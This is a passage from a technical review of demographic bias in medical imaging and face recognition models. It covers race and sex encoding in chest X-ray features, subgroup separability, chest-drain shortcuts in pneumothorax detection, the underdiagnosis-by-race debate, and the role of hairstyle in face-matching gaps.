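| Disease model trained on white patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
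| Network trained on ImageNet photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Untrained network with random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet network had never been trained on X-rays, so it could not have learned to extract race from them, yet race could be predicted from its features as well as from the disease model's. A high score for predicting race from a model's features therefore does not show whether its last layer uses race, though a low score would be evidence that it doesn't, because the layer cannot use information that the features lack.

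Glocker and colleagues also trained a model to predict disease, sex and race together. Sex, disease and race mostly varied along different directions in its features, as in the two-feature example. They found no strong evidence that the disease models used race, but they cautioned that their methods could miss weak links, and the models' scores for effusion were slightly shifted for Black patients.

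Among later studies, *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* reports clearer separation by sex and race in a foundation model than in a model trained only on CheXpert. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that sex, age and race could be predicted from another foundation model's features more accurately than three experienced radiologists could judge them from the same X-rays. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* extends the frozen-feature test to eye and skin images and links the encoding of group information to fairness gaps.

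*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) measured encoding and use separately on 230,697 images from MIMIC-CXR, a set of hospital X-rays linked to medical records. For each of 24 patient characteristics, it ran an erasure test like Sharma's but without matched patients, removing the part of the features that varied linearly with the characteristic.

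| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the features | Average AUC lost after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or white) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Removing heart failure caused the largest loss, although an audit that ranked these characteristics by how well the features encoded them would put it last and sex first. The odds ratio between a characteristic and a finding, which measures the strength of their association, explained about half the variation in the losses. How well the features encoded the characteristic explained very little more.

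Removing group information also left accuracy gaps in place. Across six models, the AUC gap between the best-served and worst-served racial groups averaged 0.071 before race information was removed and 0.070 afterwards. Kim and colleagues think the gaps reflect differences in how findings and labels are distributed across the groups. But their method removes only linear information. A small neural network could still recover sex from the altered features with an AUC of 0.97 and race with an AUC of 0.91, so a more complex diagnostic layer might still use that information.

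Encoding also seems to be a poor guide to privacy risk. On CheXpert, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) found that how strongly a model encoded a patient's demographics was unrelated to that patient's privacy risk.

### When a model can learn a separate rule for each group

Encoding matters more when the relation between image and label differs between groups. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, start from an identity:

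p(y|x) = Σₐ p(y|x,a) · p(a|x)

Here p(y|x,a) is the chance of label y for members of group a with image x, and p(a|x) is the chance that a patient with that image belongs to group a. Subgroup separability refers to this second factor, which describes how well the image reveals the group.

Suppose doctors miss a quarter of the sick patients in group 1 and none in group 0. Among patients with a certain kind of faint scan, 60% in each group are actually sick. In the training data, 60% of these patients will be labeled sick in group 0 but only 45% in group 1. If the scan reveals the group, a well-fitted model learns both numbers. With a threshold of 50%, it flags these patients in group 0 but not in group 1. If the scan reveals nothing about the group, and the groups are equally large, the model gives all of these patients the average score of 52.5% and flags them.

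Hiding the group from a model doesn't always help. On even fainter scans, 55% of patients are sick, but the labels mark 55% as sick in group 0 and only 41% in group 1. A model that can tell the groups apart misses only the sick patients in group 1. A model that can't gives everyone a 48% chance of being sick and misses the sick patients in both groups. The second model misses more people, but a fairness measure would show a gap only in the first.

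Jones and colleagues measured separability in five datasets by training classifiers to predict the group:

| Images | Dataset | Sex | Age (under 60, or 60 and over) | Race or skin type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | PAPILA | 0.642 | 0.812 | |
| Skin images | HAM10000 | 0.723 | 0.803 | |
| Skin images | Fitzpatrick17k | | | 0.891 |
| Chest X-rays | CheXpert | 0.980 | 0.920 | 0.936 |
| Chest X-rays | MIMIC-CXR | 0.986 | 0.930 | 0.951 |

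For each of these eleven cases, Jones and colleagues relabelled a random 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy. They trained ten disease models on the corrupted labels and ten on the original ones, then tested them all on the original labels. The corruption caused statistically significant harm only where separability was above 0.9. It mostly harmed the mislabelled group, as the identity predicts, but for sex in MIMIC-CXR the other group also lost accuracy. They suggest that the model had learned separate rules for men and women, leaving fewer examples for each rule.

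The 0.9 cutoff also separates the chest X-rays, which are all above it, from the photographs of eyes and skin, which are all below it. The datasets differ in size and difficulty too, and PAPILA is so small that the experiment could have missed real harm. The experiment supports the predicted mechanism, but it cannot show that 0.9 is a general threshold.

They also applied the frozen-feature test to these models. In the models trained on corrupted labels, group was easier to predict from the features where it was easier to predict from the images. The models trained on the original labels showed no significant association between the two. Glocker and colleagues' objection carries less weight here, because the two sets of models had the same images and architecture and differed only in their labels.

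Separability lets a model learn a difference between groups, whether or not the difference is spurious. Suppose the labels in the faint-scan example were correct, and 45% of these patients in group 1 really were sick, compared with 60% in group 0. The same separability would then make the model more accurate. Jones and Glocker relate separability to the causal path from A to X_A, the features that reveal the group. That path alone doesn't determine how the group relates to the disease.

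### Distance between groups with the same label

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, measure how far apart groups are inside the model. They wanted to know why performance on some groups depends heavily on their allocation (their share of a fixed training budget), while performance on others hardly changes. Their latent separation hypothesis is that allocation matters more when the groups are further apart in the starting model's representation.

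They compare only examples with the same label. Otherwise, a group with more sick patients would look different just because sick and healthy patients have different representations. For representation Z and label y, the total variation distance is

TV = ½ Σ_z |P(Z=z | Y=y, A=1) − P(Z=z | Y=y, A=0)|

For instance, suppose Z can take three values, which occur in 50%, 30% and 20% of sick men and in 40%, 30% and 30% of sick women. The distance is half of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1, or 0.1. So no classifier using Z can have detection rates for sick men and sick women that differ by more than 10 percentage points. The distance ranges from 0, when the two distributions are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap.

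The main theorem concerns two models that share a representation but have last layers trained on different mixes of the groups. If the distance is at most ε for each label, then for either group a

|ACC′(a) − ACC″(a)| ≤ 2ε + |ACC′ − ACC″|

ACC is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on positive examples and its accuracy on negative examples. ACC(a) is balanced accuracy within group a. The first version of the paper had 4ε, and a later version has the tighter 2ε.

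The proof has two steps. First, if the groups have nearly the same distribution of Z, any last layer's accuracy on one group is within ε of its accuracy on everyone. Second, this holds for both models, so their accuracies on the group can differ by at most 2ε plus the difference in their overall accuracies. If ε is 0.05 and the two models are right 80% and 81% of the time overall, their accuracies on one group can differ by at most 11 points.

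The theorem requires a fixed representation and a fixed test population. Alloula and colleagues also assume that changing the mix of groups leaves the frequency of each label unchanged, both overall and within each group, which in practice means the condition must be equally common in the two groups. The inequality holds without this assumption because it treats each label separately. But if the condition is more common in one group, changing the mix also changes how many sick patients the model learns from, and an effect of prevalence could be mistaken for an effect of the mix.

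The guarantee is also informative only when separation is low, in which case it limits how much the mix can affect a group beyond any change in overall accuracy. The claim that more separated groups are more sensitive to the mix therefore rests on experiments.

In those experiments, Alloula and colleagues approximate the distance between groups by reducing the representation to fewer dimensions, calculating the distance along each one, and taking the average. This can miss differences that appear only in combinations of features. If one group has the feature pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the other has (0, 1) and (1, 0), each feature has the same distribution in both groups, but the pair identifies the group perfectly. In small samples, the approximation instead overestimates the distance. In their skin dataset, even randomly chosen groups had a distance above 0.25. Alloula and colleagues obtained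 similar results with two other distance measures, one of which accounts for how features vary together.

### Coloured digits

Their simplest experiment uses handwritten digits coloured red or green. The model has to tell even digits from odd ones, which depends on the digit and not its colour. Alloula and colleagues split the images by colour and, separately, into low digits (below five) and high digits. In both splits, the groups were the same size and had the same share of even digits, and the model was equally accurate on them at the start. The usual explanations for needing more data therefore gave no reason to expect the two splits to behave differently.

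Low and high digits were 0.17 apart, about twice as far as the two colours, whose separation was close to that of random groups. The researchers then retrained the last layer on 11 mixes, from 0% to 100% of one group, keeping the total number of images fixed. Accuracy on low or high digits fell sharply as their share shrank. The mix of colours hardly affected accuracy, and a model retrained only on red digits could still classify green ones.

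### X-rays, skin images and comments

Alloula and colleagues repeated the procedure on three real tasks: detecting effusion in MIMIC-CXR, identifying malignant skin lesions in HAM10000, and recognising toxic online comments in Civil Comments. They fitted a straight line to each group's performance as its share rose from 0% to 100%, then averaged the two groups' slopes. The table gives the resulting change in balanced accuracy, in percentage points.

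| Task | Groups | Last layer retrained | Whole model retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | Frontal or side view | 0.1 | 3.4 |
| Effusion | Portable or fixed scanner | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Effusion | Age | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Effusion | Sex | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Effusion | White or non-white | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 2.0 | 12.9 |
| Skin lesions | Sex | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Toxicity | Mentions sexual orientation or not | 0.0 | 9.4 |
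| Toxicity | Mentions race or not | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Toxicity | Written before or after 2017 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

A model can predict a patient's sex almost perfectly from a chest X-ray, but the share of men and women in the training data made almost no difference to effusion detection. A model that can distinguish two groups doesn't need examples of both if the same rule works for each. In the skin images, where sex is harder to predict, the share of each sex in the training data mattered more. How easily groups can be told apart from the input is therefore a poor guide to how to divide the training data between them.

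Separation inside the starting model was a better guide. It had a statistically significant correlation with the change in loss in all three datasets, including when the researchers retrained the whole model or trained one from scratch. Training from scratch made the effects about ten times as large as retraining only the last layer. But changes in loss do not always affect decisions. View was among the most separated attributes in the X-ray model, yet when the researchers retrained only the last layer, the mix of views changed accuracy by 0.1 points.

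Alloula and colleagues also tested whether a group's rarity, low initial accuracy or label imbalance could explain its sensitivity. None did so consistently. In the toxicity data, however, initial accuracy and label imbalance had absolute correlations with sensitivity of 0.93 and 0.95. Comments mentioning sexual orientation or race were rarer and more often toxic than other comments. With only six ways of grouping the comments, the data cannot clearly distinguish these explanations from latent separation.

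### Pushing the groups together

Alloula and colleagues tested whether separation causes sensitivity by changing the separation directly. During the initial training of an X-ray model, they added a penalty for the distance between the average features of frontal and side views with the same diagnosis. They measured the effects on five attributes that had shown high separation: view, scanner, patient position, support devices and age.

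| Model | Average separation | Overall accuracy | Change in group accuracy across mixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.995 | 79.4% | 1.0 point |
| With the penalty | 0.87 | 73.7% | 0.0 points |

The sensitivity disappeared, which supports a causal role for separation. But a distance of 0.87 is still very high, and at that distance the theorem's bound is far above 1, so it guarantees nothing. Separation alone evidently doesn't determine sensitivity, since this model's groups were still well separated and it showed no sensitivity. The penalty also lowered accuracy by almost six points. It may have removed features the model needed for diagnosis, and a model without those features would benefit less from any particular mix of data. Alloula and colleagues describe the result as preliminary and did not design the penalty as a practical remedy.

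### Choosing data for a foundation model

Separation is most useful if developers can measure it before they collect more data. Alloula and colleagues tried this with two radiology foundation models, CheXagent and RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2, each trained on more than a million images. They extracted features from MIMIC-CXR images and trained only a new classification layer on them to detect effusion.

In both models, imaging attributes such as view and scanner separated the groups most, followed by age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers therefore predicted that balancing the imaging attributes would help most. Using equal numbers of frontal and side views, or of portable and fixed scans, raised average group accuracy by more than two points in CheXagent and more than three in RAD-DINO-MAIRA-2. Balancing by sex or race had little effect. Across attributes, the correlation between separation and sensitivity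 ranged from 0.60 to 0.95.

These gains are the difference between an even split and a dataset that contains only one of the groups. About 65% of the images in MIMIC-CXR are frontal views, so a hospital starting from that mix would probably gain less. The results also depend on how researchers define the groups. Alloula and colleagues point out that a null result for white and non-white patients does not show that ethnicity is irrelevant, because "non-white" combines many different populations.

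### Does stable separation mean that a difference is real?

When Alloula and colleagues retrained whole models, the separation between groups stayed roughly constant whatever the mix of training data. They suggest the cause is "non-spurious shifts in the features necessary to predict Y across groups". In their example, the signs of disease differ between frontal and side X-rays, so a model has to represent the two views differently to diagnose disease from both.

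This explanation is reasonable for X-ray view, because the two images show the chest from different directions. But the evidence for it comes from knowing how X-rays work. The constant separation adds little evidence, because a shortcut could also produce it.

In MIMIC-CXR, for example, 35% of portable scans show effusion, compared with 11% of scans from fixed machines. Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients who are too ill to move, so a model could treat traces of the scanner as evidence of effusion. It would then have to represent portable and fixed scans differently, even for patients with the same diagnosis. Raising the share of portable scans from 30% to 70% changes neither the 35% nor the 11%, so the shortcut stays useful and the model keeps the groups separate. Portable scans may also need a different representation for a legitimate reason, since fluid settles differently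 in a patient who is lying down. Separation that persists when the share changes could therefore come from the shortcut, from this physical difference, or from both.

The digit experiment doesn't rule out shortcuts, because half the digits of each colour were even. If 90% of red digits and 10% of green ones had been even, a model that relied only on colour would have given every red digit one representation and every green one another. Among even digits, the distance between the colours would have been 1, the maximum, although colour is irrelevant to the task.

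A third possibility is that retraining didn't change the representation much. The mixes ranged from 0% to 100%, and a model retrained on frontal views alone gains nothing from keeping side views separate. If that model still separates them, the separation is probably left over from the starting model. Foundation models separate men from women more than the specialised X-ray model does, and Alloula and colleagues attribute this to the foundation models' broad features rather than to what any one diagnosis requires.

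A better test would change the link between group and label. Researchers could resample the data so that effusion was equally common in portable and fixed scans, then train a new model. If the separation shrank, the difference in prevalence had probably helped to produce it. If it remained, the two kinds of scan might require different representations, or the model might encode the scanner without using it, as Achara and colleagues' balanced face models seem to have done with sex.

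Even when separation correctly predicts that more data from a group will raise accuracy, it doesn't show that the model is learning the right thing. In Civil Comments, 26% of comments that mention sexual orientation are labelled toxic, compared with 11% of the rest. If the annotators judged the comments fairly, higher accuracy is an improvement. If they reacted to the mention itself, as workers reacted to dialect in a study by Sap and colleagues, the model would learn to copy that reaction from the extra data, and its measured accuracy would still rise.

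## Contested cases: chest X-rays and faces

Researchers have disagreed for years about the causes of three performance gaps. Chest X-ray models diagnose some diseases more accurately in one sex than in the other, and they miss disease more often in some racial groups. Face recognition systems make more mistakes with women than with men. In all three disputes, opinion shifted when researchers held another variable fixed, such as a treatment device, the hospital or a hairstyle.

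### Too few women in the training data?

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested whether unbalanced training data make X-ray models worse for one sex. They used ChestX-ray14, which contains 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) research hospital, labelled for 14 conditions. They built training sets in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images were of women. Each set had the same number of images and the same number of cases of each disease, so a difference in prevalence could not explain the results.

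Models trained on one sex did worse on the other. Even when a sex made up 25% of the training images, its average AUC was significantly lower than with balanced training. Balanced training worked about as well for each sex as training on that sex alone. The pattern held in a second dataset, CheXpert, and for three types of neural network. Larrazabal and colleagues attributed it to structural differences between male and female X-rays, and urged regulators to ask about the sex balance of training data.

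The experiment shows that a group's share of the training data can affect a model's accuracy on that group. But it doesn't show that imbalance causes the gaps in ordinary models, because the original datasets weren't very unbalanced. Women supplied 43.5% of the NIH images and about 40% of CheXpert's. The effect also seems to vary with the disease and the dataset, since Alloula and colleagues found that the mix of sexes hardly mattered for detecting effusion.

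*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) reports a clear counterexample. Models trained on NIH chest X-rays were more accurate for men at detecting pneumothorax (a lung collapse caused by air leaking into the space around the lung), even when all the training images came from women.

### Breast tissue

In 2021, Ganz, Holm and Feragen suggested another explanation for the gap, that breast tissue obscures parts of the lungs. Radiologists already knew that this tissue can leave the lungs underexposed. If this caused the gap, the difference between the sexes would be non-spurious, and a model would need to learn how disease looks behind denser tissue.

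Weng and colleagues tested the idea on the NIH and CheXpert data. Some patients had as many as 184 X-rays, so they kept one per patient, and they preferred an image with a disease label because "no finding" labels are often wrong. They then made three comparisons:

- **Between datasets:** In the NIH data, pneumothorax models were better for men at every mix of the sexes. In CheXpert, they were better for women.
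- **With the breasts cropped out:** Removing the lower two fifths of every image slightly reduced accuracy for both sexes but did not close the gap.
- **Across datasets:** Pneumothorax models had a large gap only when Weng and colleagues tested them on NIH images, whichever dataset had supplied the training images.

Women have breast tissue in both datasets, so it cannot by itself explain why the gap reverses. The cropping result is weaker evidence than the comparison across datasets, because cropping also removes the lower lungs, which changes the task. A model that had never trained on NIH images did better on NIH men, so something about the NIH test images or their labels must have made the men's cases easier. Weng and colleagues concluded that unknown factors specific to each dataset were responsible. Breast tissue could still have a small effect that these factors hide.

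### Chest drains

Doctors often treat pneumothorax with a chest drain, a tube that removes the trapped air and shows up on X-rays. A model that relies on the tube will identify patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated, but it will help little with new patients. Drains are therefore a shortcut if the model is meant for first diagnosis. Before anyone connected drains with the sex gap, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found that an NIH model had an AUC of 0.94 on images with drains and 0.77 on images without.

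Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, came to focus on chest drains after looking for clusters of similar images on which a model did badly. They took the model's features, reduced them to 128 numbers per image, and clustered the sick and healthy patients separately. They then ranked the clusters by Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. If a model gives a healthy patient a 90% chance of disease, for instance, the squared difference is 0.81.

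The best and worst clusters differed in how many patients had drains. The model was also more confident of pneumothorax when it saw a drain, in both sexes and both datasets, and whether or not the patient had pneumothorax. Olesen and colleagues then compared drain rates by sex:

| Dataset | Patients | Men with a drain | Women with a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | With pneumothorax | 49.5% | 42.8% |
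| CheXpert | With pneumothorax | 50.5% | 50.2% |
| CheXpert | Without pneumothorax | 23.0% | 14.7% |

These rates could explain why the gap reverses. Consider a detector that looks only for drains. Its AUC is

½ + ½ × (share of sick patients with a drain − share of healthy patients with a drain)

In CheXpert, this is 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women, because drains are a less reliable sign of pneumothorax in men. In the NIH data, a larger share of sick men than sick women have drains, so the same detector would do better on men there if drains are equally common among healthy men and women. Olesen and colleagues could not check this because nobody had labelled drains in the healthy NIH patients.

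Olesen and colleagues tested the explanation on CheXpert by equalising the share of men and women with drains in the test data. AUC differed significantly between the sexes before balancing (p < 0.001) but not afterwards (p > 0.1). They concluded that the drain shortcut causes a large part of the gap.

This is the best evidence in the dispute, but only 972 CheXpert X-rays had drain labels, and a non-significant gap may not be zero. Olesen and colleagues ran the balancing test only on CheXpert, whereas the large gaps that Weng and colleagues found across datasets appeared on NIH images. The explanation for those gaps relies on the drain rates among sick patients.

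Severity could be a confounder too. Patients with a larger pneumothorax may be more likely to get a drain and easier to diagnose, so balancing the drains would partly balance severity. Ferrante and Echeveste (2024) warn in *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* that severity can distort comparisons between groups, because advanced disease is easier to detect. But severity cannot easily explain why the model was also more confident about patients who had a drain and no pneumothorax.

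Balancing the test data did not change the model. If the model relies on drains, it will still do badly on untreated patients of both sexes, who most need a diagnosis. An audit that looked only at the gap between men and women could miss this.

Olesen and colleagues also examined atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and noticed ECG wires in many images. They labelled 100 images from each of the best and worst clusters. Among patients without atelectasis, 95% of the images in the worst cluster had wires, compared with 10% in the best. Among patients with atelectasis, 50% of the images in the worst cluster had wires, compared with 99% in the best. A model that uses wires as a sign of disease would produce this pattern. But the researchers did not report how often men and women had wires, or balance the test data for wires, so wires remain only a possible cause of the sex gap in atelectasis.

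### Newer models and the sex gap

Newer models can also learn the drain shortcut. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built CheXpert training data in which 75% of pneumothorax patients had a drain and 75% of other patients did not. An ordinary model reached an AUC of 0.995 at separating sick patients with drains from healthy patients without them. For sick patients without drains and healthy patients with them, its AUC was 0.23, meaning it usually gave the healthy patient the higher score. A classifier built on a large pretrained medical image model was also overconfident about patients with drains.

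Kina and Petersen then recalibrated the scores separately for patients with and without drains, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. Suppose that 75% of patients with drains are sick, compared with 25% of those without. A healthy patient with a drain has a score of 0.80, and a sick patient without one has a score of 0.60. Adjusting both groups to a prevalence of 50% divides the healthy patient's odds by three and multiplies the sick patient's odds by three. Their scores become 0.57 and 0.82, so the sick patient now ranks higher.

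In the experiment, recalibration raised the AUC on the difficult cases from 0.23 to 0.73. The model's features therefore still contained evidence of pneumothorax, which its reliance on drains had overridden. The method requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. The test set had only 100 images, and the researchers had set the strength of the shortcut themselves. They gave no results by sex.

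*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found a much smaller drain effect. The study trained simple classifiers on the features of MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. On NIH pneumothorax cases, the AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, and performance did not differ notably between the sexes. This fits the idea that the sex gap comes from drains, since a model that relies on them less should have a smaller gap. But the drain labels for healthy patients came from an automatic classifier, and three of the five "no drain" images that Pedersen and colleagues inspected contained a drain. Such errors could hide part of the drain effect.

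Lotfinia and colleagues also tested for sex gaps and found no significant difference in AUC in four of five datasets, including NIH and CheXpert. In the fifth, PadChest from Spain, 8 of 54 models had a significant gap. Seven of those were models for detecting an enlarged heart, and their AUC was 0.023 to 0.036 higher for women. However, false positive rates differed between the sexes in 93 of 117 models on MIMIC-CXR and 55 of 117 on CheXpert.

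Breast tissue now seems unlikely to be the main cause of the older gaps, and drains are the best explanation for the pneumothorax gap in CheXpert. The cause of the NIH gap is less certain, because nobody has shown that balancing drains removes it.

### Underdiagnosis and race

Gichoya and colleagues showed that models can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, so a racial gap in a model's performance could come from using race as a shortcut. It could also come from doctors overlooking disease in some groups, or from real differences between the patients.

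In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on more than 700,000 X-rays from the NIH, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR datasets. They focused on the label "no finding", which means the patient has none of the listed diseases. Their "underdiagnosis rate" is the share of patients with a recorded disease whom the model labels "no finding".

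In MIMIC-CXR, the only dataset in the study with recorded race, this rate was higher for Black and Hispanic patients than for other groups. It was also higher for women, patients under 20, and patients on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes. Hispanic women had a higher rate than white women.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argued that random errors could not explain these results, because the groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms. A model that simply made more errors on a group would produce more of both. They concluded that the models selectively underdiagnose these groups, perhaps amplifying underdiagnosis by doctors already reflected in the labels.

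### The reply about dataset bias

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, replied that differences in age and prevalence could produce the same pattern. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had used a single threshold for all patients, but the share of patients with "no finding" varies considerably. Among women in CheXpert, it is:

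| Age | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 40 | 7% | 9% | 9% |
| Under 40 | 15% | 14% | 21% |

A model that can predict a patient's age from the image will therefore assign young patients a lower probability of disease. At a shared threshold, it will miss a larger share of cases among them and raise fewer false alarms, even if every label is correct.

Errors in the test labels can also make a fairer model look worse. Suppose two groups each have 100 sick and 100 healthy patients, and doctors wrongly record 25 of the sick patients in group B as healthy. A model that copies the doctors perfectly appears to make no errors, but it misses a quarter of the sick patients in group B. A better model that flags every sick patient and no one else will flag 25 of the 125 patients in group B recorded as healthy. Its apparent false alarm rate is therefore 20% in group B and zero in group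 A.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each dataset at random, so their training and test data shared any bias of this kind. The measured gaps are trustworthy only if the test labels are mostly correct. But then the training labels must be mostly correct too, and the models can't have learned underdiagnosis from them. Bernhardt and colleagues also noted that the software used to label CheXpert from radiologists' reports had an F1 score as low as 0.76 for "no finding", which suggests many errors.

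The original paper had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that equal underdiagnosis rates are desirable even when prevalence differs, because patients with undetected disease suffer whatever the reason it was missed. Bernhardt and colleagues accepted that the harm might be the same, but argued that the remedy depends on the cause, because new thresholds can correct for a difference in prevalence but not for wrong labels.

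### X-ray views and thresholds

Lotter's 2024 study, *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays*, proposed the way technicians take the image as another factor. According to Lotfinia and colleagues, Lotter reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by choosing a separate threshold for each X-ray view.

A hypothetical example shows why this can work. A model misses 10% of sick patients in one X-ray view and 30% in another. If 80% of group A's sick patients are X-rayed in the easier view, the model misses 14% of them. If only 50% of group B's sick patients are, it misses 20% of them. Setting a separate threshold for each view, so that the model misses 15% in both, would close the gap between the groups without using anyone's race. It might also cause more false alarms in the harder view.

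But views don't seem to explain all of the racial differences. Lotfinia and colleagues found significant racial differences in false positive rates within two hospitals, but none in AUC. When they also compared only patients with the same view, the difference in false positives remained significant in 102 of 117 models. When they held age fixed too, it remained significant in 88.

Models that raised fewer false alarms for a group also tended to miss more disease in that group. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, the median model raised false alarms on 28% of images without the finding for white patients and 13% for Hispanic patients. It detected the finding in 70% of images that had it for white patients and 50% for Hispanic patients. This resembles the pattern Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported. But the racial differences in detection rates were not statistically significant within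 either hospital, so the evidence on missed disease is weaker than the evidence on false alarms.

Lotfinia and colleagues also trained image encoders (the part of a model that extracts features) on equal numbers of X-rays from each racial group. The median gap in false positives was 9.6 points, compared with 9.2 for the public encoders and 9.3 for an encoder with random weights. The random encoder had learned nothing, so the gap doesn't depend on an encoder having learned a racial shortcut, though the final classifier could still have used racial information in the features. Lotfinia and colleagues recommend checking thresholds before retraining a model, but they did not test whether new thresholds would safely remove the gap.

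Insurance type was closely tied to age. Patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of X-rays from people with Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. Within hospitals, false positive rates differed significantly between insurance groups in 116 of 117 models, but in only 18 when Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients in the same age band. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had left Medicare out of their results because of its link with age.

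Researchers still disagree about how much of the racial gap disappears when patients are comparable. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* describes earlier work by Glocker and colleagues as showing that the gaps tend to disappear after adjustment for age, sex and disease. Lotfinia and colleagues describe the same work as reducing only some of the differences in error rates. Their own comparisons held hospital, view and age fixed but not prevalence, which could explain some of the remaining differences. Large age gaps persist in newer models. On MIMIC-CXR, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that underdiagnosis rates differed by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40.

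The error rates clearly differ between racial groups at a shared threshold, but no study has yet shown that doctors' underdiagnosis caused the difference. To find out, researchers would need test labels that don't come from the same reports, such as confirmed clinical outcomes.

### Face recognition and hairstyles

Face recognition systems give each pair of photographs a similarity score and count the pair as a match if the score is above a threshold. They can wrongly match two different people or fail to match two photographs of the same person. Both errors tend to be more common for women, with pairs showing different women scoring too high and pairs showing the same woman scoring too low.

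Too little training data was again a popular explanation. *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy* (2021), by Albiero and colleagues, reports that training on equal numbers of men and women did not make accuracy equal. Training data that was 75% female gave the smallest gap. But this mix generally did not give the highest accuracy for women, for men or on average, so a developer who chose it to narrow the gap might make the system less accurate for both women and men.

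Make-up was another suspected cause, since it can reduce recognition accuracy and women in many test sets wear more of it than men. Albiero and colleagues attribute the gap to a combination of hairstyles, make-up and face shape.

*The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem* (2022), by Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, tested hairstyle more directly. Hair can cover different parts of the face in men and women, so the researchers selected test images in which similar parts of men's and women's faces were visible. The accuracy gap between men and women largely disappeared for both African-American and Caucasian faces, whether the researchers used ArcFace, a common face matcher, or a matcher trained on equal numbers of men and women. They concluded that differences in how hair covers the face are enough to explain nearly all of the gap.

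Hairstyle could be a shortcut, a real difference or a measurement problem, depending partly on how the matcher uses it. If the matcher uses hair to identify people, hair is a shortcut, and the matcher may wrongly match two women with similar haircuts or fail to recognise one who has changed hers. Hair that covers a cheek or forehead also hides information that any matcher would need, which is a real difference in the images. The balanced test does not separate these two effects, but researchers could do so by changing the hair in a photograph while keeping the same parts of the face visible.

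For example, suppose that a matcher fails on 1% of comparisons when the face is fully visible and on 3% when hair covers part of it, regardless of sex. If hair covers part of the face for 70% of women and 20% of men, the error rates are 2.4% for women and 1.4% for men. On a test balanced for face visibility, the two rates are equal. The balanced test is the right one for checking whether the matcher handles women's faces worse than equally visible men's faces, and for that purpose the original gap is a measurement problem. But women who use the system with their ordinary hairstyles will still experience a 2.4% error rate. For them the difference is real, and it will persist unless the matcher improves or the photographs show more of the face.

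*Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) still lists hairstyle among the contributors to gaps in face recognition, along with differences in regions of the face. Changes in hairstyle seem to mislead people too. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026), participants sometimes rejected a genuine photograph of a suspect because the hairstyle had changed. This observation was incidental, and the study did not compare men with women, but it suggests that having a person check the matches might not remove the problem.

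### What the cases have in common

The data that researchers first examined often lacked the variable that mattered. CheXpert was released without drain labels, so Olesen and colleagues used labels that other researchers had collected later. Without them, an audit by sex could find the pneumothorax gap but could not trace it to drains. Recording more about each patient still may not explain a gap, because the new variable may be a proxy for something else, as drains may be for severity.

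The explanations also transfer poorly between datasets. In CheXpert, the sexes differ in how many healthy patients have drains, while in the NIH data they differ in how many sick patients do. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found higher underdiagnosis rates for women in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, but for men in the NIH data. The NIH hospital admits patients whose illnesses its researchers are studying, and its images and labels also differ from those in the other datasets. A claim such as "X-ray models are worse for women" is therefore incomplete without the disease and the dataset.

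Chance may explain some of the disagreements. Many patients have several X-rays, and X-rays of the same patient are not independent evidence. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the recorded races among patients, so that the groups differed only by chance. When they treated every image as independent, 52% of the tests for a false positive gap gave p < 0.05, compared with 5% when they treated each patient as the unit of analysis. The confidence intervals that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues reported came from retraining a model five times and testing it on the same patients, so they don't measure how much the gaps would vary with a different sample of patients.

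A balanced test can identify a variable that accounts for a gap, but the right response depends on whether the groups will still differ in that variable when the model is in use. Patients awaiting a first diagnosis of pneumothorax have no chest drain to treat it, so a model should learn to detect the condition without relying on drains. People will keep wearing different hairstyles, so a face matcher has to work when hair covers part of the face.

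## When reweighting and balancing work

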